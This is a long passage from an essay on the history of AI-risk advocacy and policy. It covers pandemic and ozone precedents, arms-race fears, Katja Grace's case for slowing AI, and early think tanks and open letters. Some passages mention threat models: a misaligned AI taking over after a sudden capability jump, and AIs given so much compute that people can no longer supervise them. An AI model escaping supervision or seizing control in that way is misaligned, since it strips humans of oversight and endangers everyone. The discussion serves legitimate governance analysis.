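Another alignment researcher drew more hopeful conclusions from the same events. Most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. This was too slow for a virus that spreads exponentially, but would be fast enough if AI gave several years' warning. Governments could also stop developers from releasing a dangerous AI, rather than only limiting the damage as they had with a virus that already existed. Even so, their response to the virus had probably cut deaths to a fraction of what they might have been. The researcher thought that in a slow takeoff the chance of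 extinction was below 80 per cent, and probably below 50, simply because people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible.

A third participant objected that the failures had nothing to do with novelty or lack of time. The FDA had obstructed testing, hospitals had not started reusing protective equipment even when they could see they would soon have to, and health authorities had made misleading statements. The hopeful researcher accepted that these were known problems and withdrew part of the argument, but maintained that AI would allow more time and could be stopped earlier.

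The pessimists and optimists mostly agreed about what had happened, but the pessimists compared governments' responses with what a competent government could have done, while the optimists compared them with no response at all. The optimists' comparison is reassuring for most dangers, since a response that prevents most of the deaths is worth a great deal. It is less reassuring for AI, because a response that prevents most of the disasters may still fail to prevent the one that kills everyone.

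New Zealand protected its people from Covid-19 fairly well while other countries did badly, but no border would protect a careful country from a superintelligence built carelessly in another.

Later events also supported both sides. Companies produced vaccines by the end of 2020, with substantial government funding and help. The researcher who had begun the discussion noted afterwards that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which suggested that they could learn with practice. But some had imposed travel bans when the variant was already spreading at home, although they knew by then that such bans did not work.

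### The ozone layer and nuclear weapons

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence against a general claim that governments cannot act together on an invisible danger that scientists describe. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Governments signed the protocol to limit them in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In MIRI's 2014 essay, Muehlhauser wrote that if civilisation was going to handle AGI as it had handled CFCs, there might be more urgent things to do than advance the theory of Friendly AI. Yet nobody at MIRI seems to have followed up the study's hundred pages on the subject with a proper investigation.

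One of his readers had asked in 2013 whether AI was more like CFCs, carbon dioxide or hacking. Banning CFCs cost fairly little and brought large benefits. Limiting carbon dioxide costs much more, and governments have done much less about it. AI looks more like carbon dioxide, because countries that stopped developing it would give up a great deal of money and military power. However, a powerful person can hope to escape the worst effects of climate change, but not extinction.

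Nuclear weapons are a closer match for both the stakes and the temptation. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), an essay calling for an international ban on superintelligence, used them as an example of success. People in 1945 feared that every country would get the bomb and that somebody would eventually use it, so they built a coalition and an international system to stop its spread. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but cooperated on much of this because the leaders of both expected to suffer in a nuclear war. Salamon had made a similar point about AI more than a decade earlier. Their cooperation contradicts the prediction that rivals cannot coordinate at all.

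Nuclear nonproliferation did not fully succeed. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky mentions in his essay a belief that North Korea has around fifty. The world can survive nine nuclear powers as long as none of them starts a war, but he thinks a single superintelligence anywhere would be fatal. The main treaty also let five countries keep the weapons they already had and placed most of the burden on countries that had none, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to stop those leading in AI as well.

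Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had earlier pointed out that the United States, though a leader in biological weapons, stopped developing them without waiting for other countries, because it realised that they were hard to create but easy to copy. The same reasoning could apply to AI. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them, so any agreement on AI would need inspectors who could detect cheating.

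These cases make it hard to defend a blanket distrust of governments. Governments have understood technical dangers, acted on them and cooperated with enemies. But they have not shown that they can do all of this quickly and without exceptions, which Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence requires.

### "Angry libertarian literature"

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay contains direct evidence that his distrust came from libertarian literature. Some American politicians had asked him about their proposal to ban new data centres nationally until the country had sensible regulations. He replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. The politicians later added a provision to stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules. Yudkowsky was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that politicians were in some cases much more sensible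 than "angry libertarian literature had led me to believe a few decades earlier".

In the same essay, he recalled that as a child he had read a passage by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who wrote that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. He had concluded from it that government is violence. He said he still admired Robert Heinlein, a science fiction writer popular with libertarians, but had come to think it important that lawful force is predictable and that people can avoid it.

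Yudkowsky said that books had given him a lower opinion of politicians than some of them deserved, and MIRI's staff were similarly surprised by the officials they met in 2023. His remark should not carry too much weight, because he was looking back over decades and describing one encounter that had gone well. He had also given other reasons for his distrust, including the side effects of past policies and the incentives described in *Inadequate Equilibria*. One sensible amendment also doesn't show that politicians would pass a law in time or that countries would agree on a treaty.

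In 2013, a reader of *Elites and AI* wondered whether anyone Muehlhauser quoted, other than Sergey Brin, had met any politicians. The reader quoted Brin, a co-founder of Google, who found the politicians he met "invariably thoughtful, well-meaning people", though they seemed to spend 90 per cent of their effort on hurting the other party.

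## The fear that political engagement would make things worse

A person could agree with Brin that most politicians are thoughtful and well-meaning and still not want to talk to them about superintelligence. Even officials who fully understood the danger might respond by starting a national AI project or passing a law that held back only the most careful companies. People who worried about this would not have been reassured by a more competent government, since it might build the AI sooner.

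### Starting an arms race

Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute predicted in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, December 2013) that governments would probably end up controlling AI research, because no sensible military would leave it to private companies indefinitely. He wanted countries to cooperate, since rivals in a race would skimp on safety. But a friend warned him that talking about an arms race could start one. Governments that took the idea seriously might start racing earlier, which would leave less time for research on Friendly AI.

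A reader commenting on LessWrong, under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, complained that nobody can explain why superintelligence is dangerous without also explaining that it is powerful. An official may believe that it is powerful but doubt that it is dangerous, or may fear a rival's AI more than an accident. Tomasik quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because another country would then be more likely to build it first.

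Researchers at MIRI and FHI had reasons to expect such a race to go badly. Shulman (2011) argued that competitors would be tempted to give their AIs so much computing power that people could no longer supervise them in detail, and that the countries most optimistic or careless about the risk would tend to take the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first AI. To their surprise, the danger increased as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities, so even a well-meant exchange of information between rivals could do harm.

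One LessWrong reader thought governments might overlook AI until it was too late, and suggested encouraging this neglect. Tomasik was not so sure, because two governments can sign a treaty and respond to each other's behaviour over many years, whereas a dozen private developers would find it much harder to coordinate. Someone else asked whether he had published an idea while asking whether it should be published. He had, after two private conversations in which the consensus was that he should publish it.

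Tomasik's gut feeling was that open discussion was not too risky. Powerful AI already featured in popular films, so silence would not keep the idea secret, and governments cannot design inspections for a technology they do not understand. His best argument was that governments that think about the problem decades ahead can try negotiating first, because they lose little if the talks fail, while governments that discover it late are more likely to panic. If he was right, people who kept quiet to avoid a race were missing the years when negotiation was safest.

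One alarming precedent is Szilard and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, after which the United States built the atomic bomb. Szilard wanted American research to keep up with Germany's, so he was not simply asking for restraint. Still, a government that hears from scientists about a possible weapon may decide to build it.

What governments have done about AI gives the fear less support. In August 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* discussed why people worried about AI were not fighting the AI companies. By then China was calling leadership in AI a cornerstone of its national security. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, attributed this to national pride and the value of AI for surveillance, and did not mention warnings about extinction. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, a professor at Peking University told a Communist Party conference that China should go all in to beat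 the United States to AGI. A former climate activist who reported the speech thought ChatGPT had shown that the money would be well spent. If so, governments learned more about the power of AI from AI products than from rationalists, and would have learned of it before long even if rationalists had stayed silent.

### Restraining only the careful

Alexander imagined oil companies and environmentalists going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community", and he thought AI companies and AI safety researchers lived roughly this way. The question his readers asked most often was why the safety researchers did not fight the companies instead.

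His main answer was that pressure works best on people who already care. In 2022 he thought DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were the AI companies most capable of feeling shame. If they slowed down, he argued, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather get superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, and said he had made up both dates.

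Whether a delay is worth losing the careful company's lead depends on how much the delay lowers the risk. Suppose a careful company's AI is 10 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe than a careless company's, and each extra year of safety research lowers the risk from either by 2 points. The delay must then exceed five years to make up for the lost lead. Alexander saw that the dates mattered, writing that if the true ones were 2030 and 2060, alignment might improve so much in between that even sceptics would pay attention.

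His argument works best against protest campaigns, since Facebook can ignore activists it disagrees with but has to obey the law. The worry that pressure will affect only careful companies is therefore a reason to prefer legislation to shaming, and an odd reason to stay out of politics.

Alexander did consider legislation, imagining a coalition with trade unions, civil libertarians and conservatives who dislike technology, and rules that would let only three big companies research AGI, very slowly. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated that idea, but he would have gone along with it. The biggest problem was China, which American law does not bind, so he added a third option in which China got superintelligence in 2048. When he told AI policy researchers that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

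By December 2025, Alexander was arguing that safety rules would not make America lose the AI race with China. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replied that the direct cost of a rule understates how much it slows a company down. Facebook's legal department has only about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but it holds up the work of many others. This objection is strongest against rules that require approval for every small step. A single round of tests before a release would interfere much less with everyday research.

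### Losing friends and attracting the wrong ones

Alexander also thought an open campaign would alienate the movement's allies. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them access to the newest models and listened to proposals, including one for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most people who might one day work on safety were students, academics or other AI researchers, and they generally liked AI research. If the movement tried to stop that research, they might come to see its members the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

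The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar prediction. He expected regulation to fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases, and he thought the attempt would make AI researchers regard safety researchers as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

A commenter under *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* gave a different explanation for the friendship, comparing AI safety researchers to environmentalists who work on cleaner coal and safer pipelines because they accept that people will go on using fossil fuels. The safety researchers, like AI developers, believed AI was the most important thing about the future. On this account, the two groups got along because they agreed about a great deal, and strategy had little to do with it.

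Others worried about how campaigning would affect the campaigners. One commenter cared little about annoying AI researchers but thought that people doing something close to political advocacy would soon lose their judgement. Many of the tempting ways to gain power involve exaggerating or lying. This extends the worry about arguments as soldiers to a whole career. Another participant in a 2023 discussion feared that officials would notice a close-knit group with a shared ideology gaining influence in the American and British governments, and would try to drive its members out. That danger comes from influence that outsiders cannot see, so it is a stronger objection to quiet lobbying than to public campaigning.

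In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular campaign would take up so many causes, such as stopping new data centres, that it would stop campaigning about extinction. He thinks a badly run campaign could also waste the AI safety movement's main assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

The article appeared after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a campaign group, which condemned the attack. People who fear public campaigns can cite this case, though one attack cannot settle the question. Transformer argues instead that organised politics gives angry people something better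 to do. It adds that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

### Bad rules and missing proposals

If legislators regulate a technology before anyone understands it, they may restrict the wrong things. The mistake can last for decades, because companies organise their business around the law and legislators move on to other matters.

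A reader of Astral Codex Ten explained why AI is especially hard to write rules for. An inspector can recognise dangerous nuclear research by its large amounts of radioactive material, but AI research has no such sign, and nobody could say whether a larger version of an existing language model would be an AGI or just a better search tool. The reader compared regulating AI to organising nuclear safety before nuclear physics existed, when all anyone knew was that physicists were excited about the atom and that Einstein thought it might release a lot of energy.

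Some people stayed away from policy because they could not think of anything useful to ask for. In a 2023 discussion of honesty in AI advocacy, one participant recalled having been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 and knowing of none that seemed likely to help. This person had spent several years recruiting for a secret research programme, while taking cues from people who took theirs from Yudkowsky. The participant also disliked that some effective altruists sought powerful jobs without seeming to notice that they had no proposals, but would have respected anyone who admitted to having half a plan, which was to gain influence and hope that somebody else would work out how to use it.

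Alexander found the same gap in 2022. He admired many people working on AI policy, but when he asked what the plan was, they said that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret.

People have to study policy before they can propose anything, so a lack of proposals is a poor reason to leave policy alone for years, even if it is a good reason not to lobby next week. The participant in the 2023 discussion still thought that seeking power without ideas had been a mistake, and feared that governments would do something catastrophically counterproductive. But they had been wrong to expect that nothing would alarm many people before it was too late. They resolved to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less when he did not back it with a clearly explained model.

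### Katja Grace's answers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had spent months discussing these worries with people when she published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December 2022. By slowing down AI she meant anything from reducing general funding to halting one kind of research until developers knew it was safe. She was not certain that anyone should do this, but she objected that people around her said "of course not" and then avoided the subject. She acknowledged that she saw only one part of a large community.

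She thought they applied a double standard, trying harder when they met enormous technical obstacles but ending the conversation when they met political ones. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. When they gave up and others suggested stopping the dangerous AI instead, they answered that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. If Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to technical work, she wrote, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

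Yudkowsky's case for local strategies gave him a reason to treat the two differently, but that reason was weaker by 2022, after MIRI's main research project had largely failed.

Grace answered the claim that nobody can stop a valuable technology by listing technologies that people had slowed or abandoned over concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Without any explicit agreement, countries had mostly avoided cloning people or altering their genes, and China imprisoned a researcher who edited the genes of babies. In the 1970s biologists organised a pause in research that combined DNA from different organisms, then agreed on guidelines. The FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year.

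These cases show that regulators and public opinion can hold back a profitable technology for decades. The vaccine ban also shows how long a harmful rule can last, which is what worried people about early regulation. But most of the examples had little military value. Tomasik had quoted the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a military technology it wanted and could develop. Governments restricted nuclear power stations much more successfully than they limited nuclear arsenals during the Cold War, and AI resembles both because companies and armies want it.

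A LessWrong commenter made a distinction that supports Grace's case. Fossil fuels are hard to give up because the whole economy already depends on them, whereas governments could restrict genetically modified crops at little immediate cost because the crops were new. If the same applies to AI, restricting it becomes harder each year as businesses build it into their work.

Grace argued that coordination doesn't require a world government, pointing out that nearly everyone avoids eating sand, without a treaty, because they know it's a bad idea. If AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, spreading good information might deter many people from building it. Social disapproval can deter more, and so can similar laws that countries pass separately.

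**If one country slows down, another will race ahead.** Grace answered this objection with three simple games. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds weapons loses one unit, and a player who has more weapons than the other takes all of the other's possessions, worth ten units. In what she called a suicide race, both players lose their ten units if anyone builds, and the builder loses one more. In the third game, a mixture of the two, building destroys everything half the time. The table gives a player's average result in each game.

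| Chance that building destroys everything | Build while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival holds back | Build while the rival builds | Hold back while the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 |

A player should always build when building is safe and never build when it is certain to be fatal. If it has a 50 per cent chance of being fatal, each player should copy the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

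With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and holding back is always better if it is above 90. Grace reported that the typical machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. In her simple game, leaders who believed that number would be in an ordinary arms race. But she had invented the payoffs, and extinction is surely much worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls to about 8 per cent. The upper threshold stays at 90, because holding back saves nobody once the rival is building.

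A warning about AI can lead a government to pursue the technology or to restrain it, depending on whether officials believe AI is dangerous as well as powerful. People who feared talking to governments expected officials to notice only the power, while Grace hoped they would notice both.

Grace also built a more detailed model, in which two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and tried an example that seems to favour racing. The AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom if nobody aligns it. The rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Each player's safety work also helps the other player, but half as much. Even so, the best strategy in the model is to work only on safety. This gives up any chance of winning, but it gets the rival halfway to a safe AI, which is worth more. Grace thought her models probably weren't very good,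 and used them only to show that the case for racing was far from obvious.

Grace disputed the claim that nobody can persuade enough people. She had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist in a shop gave her a long rant about it, and a driver in Santiago enthusiastically agreed with her. She suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals who argued with AI safety researchers on Twitter. She also guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown. One reader's friends and relatives, however, thought the whole idea was crazy. Both accounts are anecdotal, and agreeing with a stranger about AI risk is much easier than giving up a product.

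**A delay would be too short to matter.** Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace thought even a year was valuable because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. A short delay might also lead to a longer one. Besides, regulation and public disapproval had often held technologies back for much longer than a year or two.

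One objection was that regulators would not understand AI. Grace replied that they did not need to, because obstructing an industry takes less knowledge than making it run well, and ignorant regulators slow industries down every day without meaning to. This is a good answer if delay is the only goal, but it does not help someone who wants to stop dangerous uses of AI while safe ones continue, because a clumsy rule may stop the safe uses and allow the dangerous ones.

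Grace rejected the objection that campaigning would betray friendly AI researchers. Many AI researchers were worried themselves, and she did not think the others had any right to endanger the world. She accepted that they might punish people who tried to slow them down, but said that safety researchers should call this a risk of punishment rather than describe their own campaign as a betrayal. Many people outside the AI safety community could also campaign without betraying anyone.

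### Replies from people who still disagreed

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, still opposed slowing AI down after reading the essay. He worried about what researchers call an overhang. While a law holds back the training of new models, chips keep getting cheaper and programmers keep finding more efficient methods. Whoever resumes training can then make a much larger jump than before, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Another opponent of pausing AI attributed nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such sudden jumps, because developers would have little time to study each system and correct their mistakes.

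A pause that banned large training runs but left chip production alone would create an overhang. Limits on chips, one of the options Grace had listed, would make it smaller. Grace had also considered the related argument that fast progress now makes later progress smoother. She was unsure whether this was true and knew of no decisive analysis.

Shah also refined Alexander's point about careful companies. If the public demanded limits on computing power for companies that build AGI, the limits might bind only the companies that use the term "AGI" and have AGI safety teams, while others could say they were just making powerful tools. The suggestion that a law treats everyone alike therefore doesn't hold for a badly written one. Legislators could avoid the problem by basing the rule on computing power or dangerous abilities rather than on what companies call their products.

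His last reason was personal. He had limited time and thought he could do more good by improving alignment techniques than by trying to prevent AGI. That is a sensible way to choose a job, but it gives other people no reason to avoid politics. Someone else proposed more generally that a community with limited resources should double the speed of safety research if that takes less money and effort than halving the speed of AI development. Either would allow the same amount of safety research before a given AI arrives. But adding people cannot speed up some work, such as waiting to see how an AI behaves after its release.

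### Did the warnings speed up AI?

The arms-race fear was about governments, but the clearest examples of warnings that backfired involve companies. Alexander wrote in 2022 that supporters of AI safety had started the best AI companies out of concern for safety. Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. Alexander guessed that its founders wanted to gather the most talented researchers under careful leaders, who would then have time to check their work before rivals caught up.

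OpenAI's founding spoiled any such plan. One headline described it as a company Elon Musk had started to make sure AI did not destroy the world. Alexander thought it had probably begun a race with DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists who believed it would be more careful.

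Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that AI could cause human extinction, became a *New York Times* bestseller. Transformer reports that the book helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and concludes that people who had wanted to avoid public attention were not paranoid. By 2025 some critics went further, calling the whole strategy of the AI "doomers" a failure and arguing that their publicity had sped up what they feared.

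Several of the founders said that warnings influenced them, which is good evidence that they did. But founders also have other motives, and a mission to save the world helps a company hire people and raise money. In the article about OpenAI's launch, Altman said that AI would probably end the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

It is much harder to tell how far these companies advanced AI beyond what would have happened without them. Google and Facebook could pay for AI research regardless of what Bostrom wrote, so capable AI would presumably still have arrived, but later. The former recruiter from the 2023 discussion was certain that people worried about AI had caused OpenAI and Anthropic to exist, and thought they might have been partly responsible for DeepMind. The recruiter also credited these people with inventing a training method, based on human feedback,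 that helped produce modern chatbots. The recruiter was less sure whether all this had done harm. It seemed bad, but the harm depended on what would have happened otherwise. ChatGPT, for example, sped up the industry but also alarmed the public and officials.

Even if the warnings did speed up AI development, outreach to technologists and investors is mainly to blame. For a talented engineer who hears that AI will transform the world and that the first team to build it must be careful, the obvious next step is to start a careful team. Yudkowsky's case for building a safe AI first could have the same effect. An ordinary voter who hears the warning cannot found an AI company and is more likely to ask someone to stop one.

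Keeping quiet did little to prevent this. Transformer describes years of private discussion between researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. These discussions left out the public, while many of the people who heard the argument could build AI or fund it. In a survey of AI safety experts about the movement's mistakes, Daniel Filan of METR said that if you learned that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

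Advocacy to governments could still have backfired. A government can also start an AI project, as the West Point discussion and the atomic bomb suggest, and it has more money than any founder. But DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not come from attempts to persuade legislators, so their history is weak evidence about what such attempts would have done. It does suggest, though, that a warning is less likely to backfire if it includes a specific request for restraint and if the people who hear it can restrain others more easily than they can build AI themselves.

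## What policy work was done before 2023

Few of the people who warned about AI before 2023 asked governments to restrain it. Some studied what governments might do, and from 2019 one funder spent heavily on getting officials better advice. Advocacy was much rarer, and the one expensive election campaign was mostly about pandemics.

### Early proposals

One of the first detailed policy proposals came from John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University who belonged to neither the rationalist community nor effective altruism. In *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), he argued that the US government should fund research on Friendly AI rather than ban or heavily regulate AI research.

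McGinnis thought nobody could enforce a ban on AI research. Nuclear weapons require large facilities, and other countries had still failed to talk North Korea out of them. AI research would be harder to stop because people could do it in a garage, with no more money than a college had. Bill Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath against research that might lead to dangerous AI. McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse, and he expected governments to prevent others from keeping the oath because armies needed better computers. Even scientists who meant to keep it would struggle to tell which discoveries might lead to dangerous AI. If the United States gave up AI, he wrote, rogue nations would have more reason to develop it.

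The remark about garages no longer fits the most capable AI, which now needs huge data centres. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, argued as early as 2015 that governments might be able to regulate AI after all, because large corporations and public bodies were doing more of the research. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, summarises his argument and several others from these years.

McGinnis proposed grants for the research itself. He doubted that officials could specify what a Friendly AI project had to do, or define success clearly enough to offer a prize. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would therefore choose projects that promised both progress and safeguards, much as expert panels choose medical research for the National Institutes of Health. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He hoped the resulting AI would stay ahead of other AIs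 and help people guard against them. This is close to Yudkowsky's local strategy, but publicly funded.

McGinnis was more optimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical work. He thought an AI need not seek power as humans do, because evolution would not have shaped it. He considered indifference to people a more likely fault, but one "much more easily cured" by programming the AI to weigh human values. If one mistake in specifying those values could be fatal, as Yudkowsky believed, the grants might have produced more capable AI without making it safe.

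In a footnote, McGinnis compared his position with MIRI's, as he understood it from the 2001 document *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote that MIRI also thought it infeasible to give up AI, but seemed to suggest "a hands-off approach by the government". McGinnis was a sympathetic outsider, and he took the early MIRI to want neither rules nor public money.

Researchers closer to MIRI did consider rules. In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and Joshua Fox, a research associate at MIRI, proposed review boards for research that might lead to AGI, similar to the university boards that examine medical and social research before it starts. University boards have no authority over private companies, though, and companies went on to build the most capable systems.

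Kaushal and Nolan (2015) worried that rules would slow only the projects that obeyed them. They preferred public funding for AGI projects that met certain criteria, perhaps as an "AI Manhattan Project". Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought governments might not act until a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. They feared that developers might then reach AGI before diplomats could negotiate a treaty.

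In 2013 MIRI published a survey of such ideas by Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala, another of its research associates and a regular LessWrong writer. They listed responses for society as a whole that ranged from doing nothing, through regulating research, to abandoning the technology. That same year MIRI cut back its outreach and studied how policy-makers had handled earlier dangers. LessWrong's wiki also had a page on regulating AI, so the mind-killer norm did not rule out discussing the subject.

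### Oxford, and the advice to wait

Much of the later research came from FHI, where Bostrom worked in a group on AI governance with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist with a law degree. They wrote the first version of a paper on policy for superintelligence in 2016, and it appeared as a book chapter in 2020.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to say something useful to people with very different politics. For example, some people think governments should do a great deal about economic inequality, and others think they should do almost nothing. The three asked how much each side should change its view if superintelligence is coming, without choosing between them. They wanted a rule that turns *X*, the importance someone gives to equality now, into the importance they should give it in that new situation.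 The rule might increase *X*, whatever its starting value. The three called this a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point, because it gives a direction from each starting position rather than a single destination.

They grouped the results under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Under efficiency, for example, they argued that a policy should be judged partly by how much good safety work it would lead to. Because a failure of global coordination could be catastrophic, they recommended that governments practise on the coordination problems they already had. They also mentioned an alternative based on the first-mover effect, which was to favour a path on which one actor gains a decisive lead and can use it to stabilise the world.

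Bostrom and colleagues left concrete policies to later work. In their acknowledgements, they thank several people from the early rationalist circle, including Hanson, Shulman, Christiano, Katja Grace and MIRI's Nate Soares, for comments and discussion. So some of the community's best-known members were helping with policy research years before 2023, even if few did it full-time.

By the middle of 2017, effective altruists were recruiting people for AI policy work. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, had just released a guide to jobs in the field. Wiblin (2017) interviewed a researcher who had helped write the guide for an accompanying piece, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. The opening questions include whether the world needed a treaty to prevent an AI arms race.

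Flynn, who had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year, gave more cautious advice that September. He thought the field lacked people who could break a vast, confused question into parts that others could study. Until someone did, he wrote, most practical policy work had to wait. Nobody knew, for instance, whether a country should have a national AI laboratory or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He reported wide agreement in the community that, apart from a few safe recommendations, it was important not to propose concrete policies too early, because it is hard to pass a law reversing one you have just lobbied for and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one.

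Flynn advised people to build careers in influential places, especially the US federal government, and to be ready to act quickly once the researchers had found a direction. His list of useful jobs included party politics and lobbying. Unlike Yudkowsky, who had low expectations of governments, Flynn expected policy to matter enormously.

The research in his plan could take so long that the window for a mass mobilisation closed while everyone was still preparing. He partly saw this weakness, warning that the window might be very narrow. He later marked the advice as no longer endorsed. A similar career guide, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", since it was easy to make things worse by accident.

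In 2019 someone considering a career in policy wrote notes with concrete proposals for the British government, borrowing from the rules for nuclear power stations. A minister would be responsible for the risk from AI. Developers would share reports of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, as nuclear operators share reports of faults. An independent regulator staffed by technical experts would set broad safety goals and let companies decide how to meet them. The writer also estimated that 0.1 per cent of the British research councils' annual budget, or about £3 million, could pay for all the technical AI safety research then under way worldwide.

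The writer published these notes only in 2022. By then they had come to fear that public money for AI research would speed up AI, but they were still very keen on a regulator. In the notes, they had also written that experts did not agree that advanced AI was dangerous, so it was unclear whether a sensible government should officially recognise the danger at all.

### Advice to governments

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge gave evidence to a House of Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018. The committee endorsed CSER's evidence on cybersecurity and a possible AI arms race, but did not recognise the risk from superintelligence.

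The largest sums went to Washington. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The grant came to $11 million a year, about 1.5 times what MIRI expected to spend in 2020. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy and announced it in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019), so at least one leading figure from the early years had moved into policy well before 2023.

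CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. He had also worked in global health and co-founded the charity New Harvest. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, he broadly shared the funder's interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. That puts him close to effective altruism, though his authority in Washington came from his government career. Helen Toner, who directed CSET's strategy, came from Open Philanthropy and had studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford group.

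Open Philanthropy expected more frequent demands for government action on AI, and wanted officials to be well informed when they came. It thought people in national security often confused having the best technology with being safe. A country can lead in AI and still suffer an accident, or frighten a rival into striking first.

But the funder also worried that regulation could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might hasten it by drawing attention to AI. It was somewhat reassured by its belief that CSET would be equally cautious. The grant was the biggest of the period for policy work, and it is good evidence that not everyone worried about AI ignored governments. It should not count as advocacy, though, because the funder hoped CSET would not hasten regulation.

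Open Philanthropy had said it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. It made a second grant in January 2021 and a third that August, even though Matheny had left that year to work on technology and national security at the White House. CSET reported that these grants brought its total funding to more than $100 million, enough to keep it going through 2025.

### Public advocacy

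The main organisation speaking publicly about AI risk was the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014. Its founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had also co-founded CSER and given money to MIRI. The institute had members and friends in both the rationalist community and effective altruism, but it worked mostly through well-known scientists who belonged to neither.

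The Future of Life Institute began by asking for research. In January 2015 it brought about 80 AI researchers, business leaders and other experts to a meeting in Puerto Rico. The institute's *2015 A Year in Review* reports that by the end almost all had signed an open letter calling for work on making AI more robust and beneficial. Thousands of others signed later. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* records that the institute then gave $7 million to AI safety research. The institute was not yet asking legislators to do anything, but its work made the subject more respectable among AI researchers, whose silence had given officials a reason to ignore it.

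A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles for AI. CSER (2017) called them a major outcome of the meeting, where all three of CSER's founders spoke. One principle says that people should place strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. In August 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released, the California legislature endorsed the whole list, with a unanimous vote in the state senate, according to Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The resolution was not binding, which may be why it met so little resistance.

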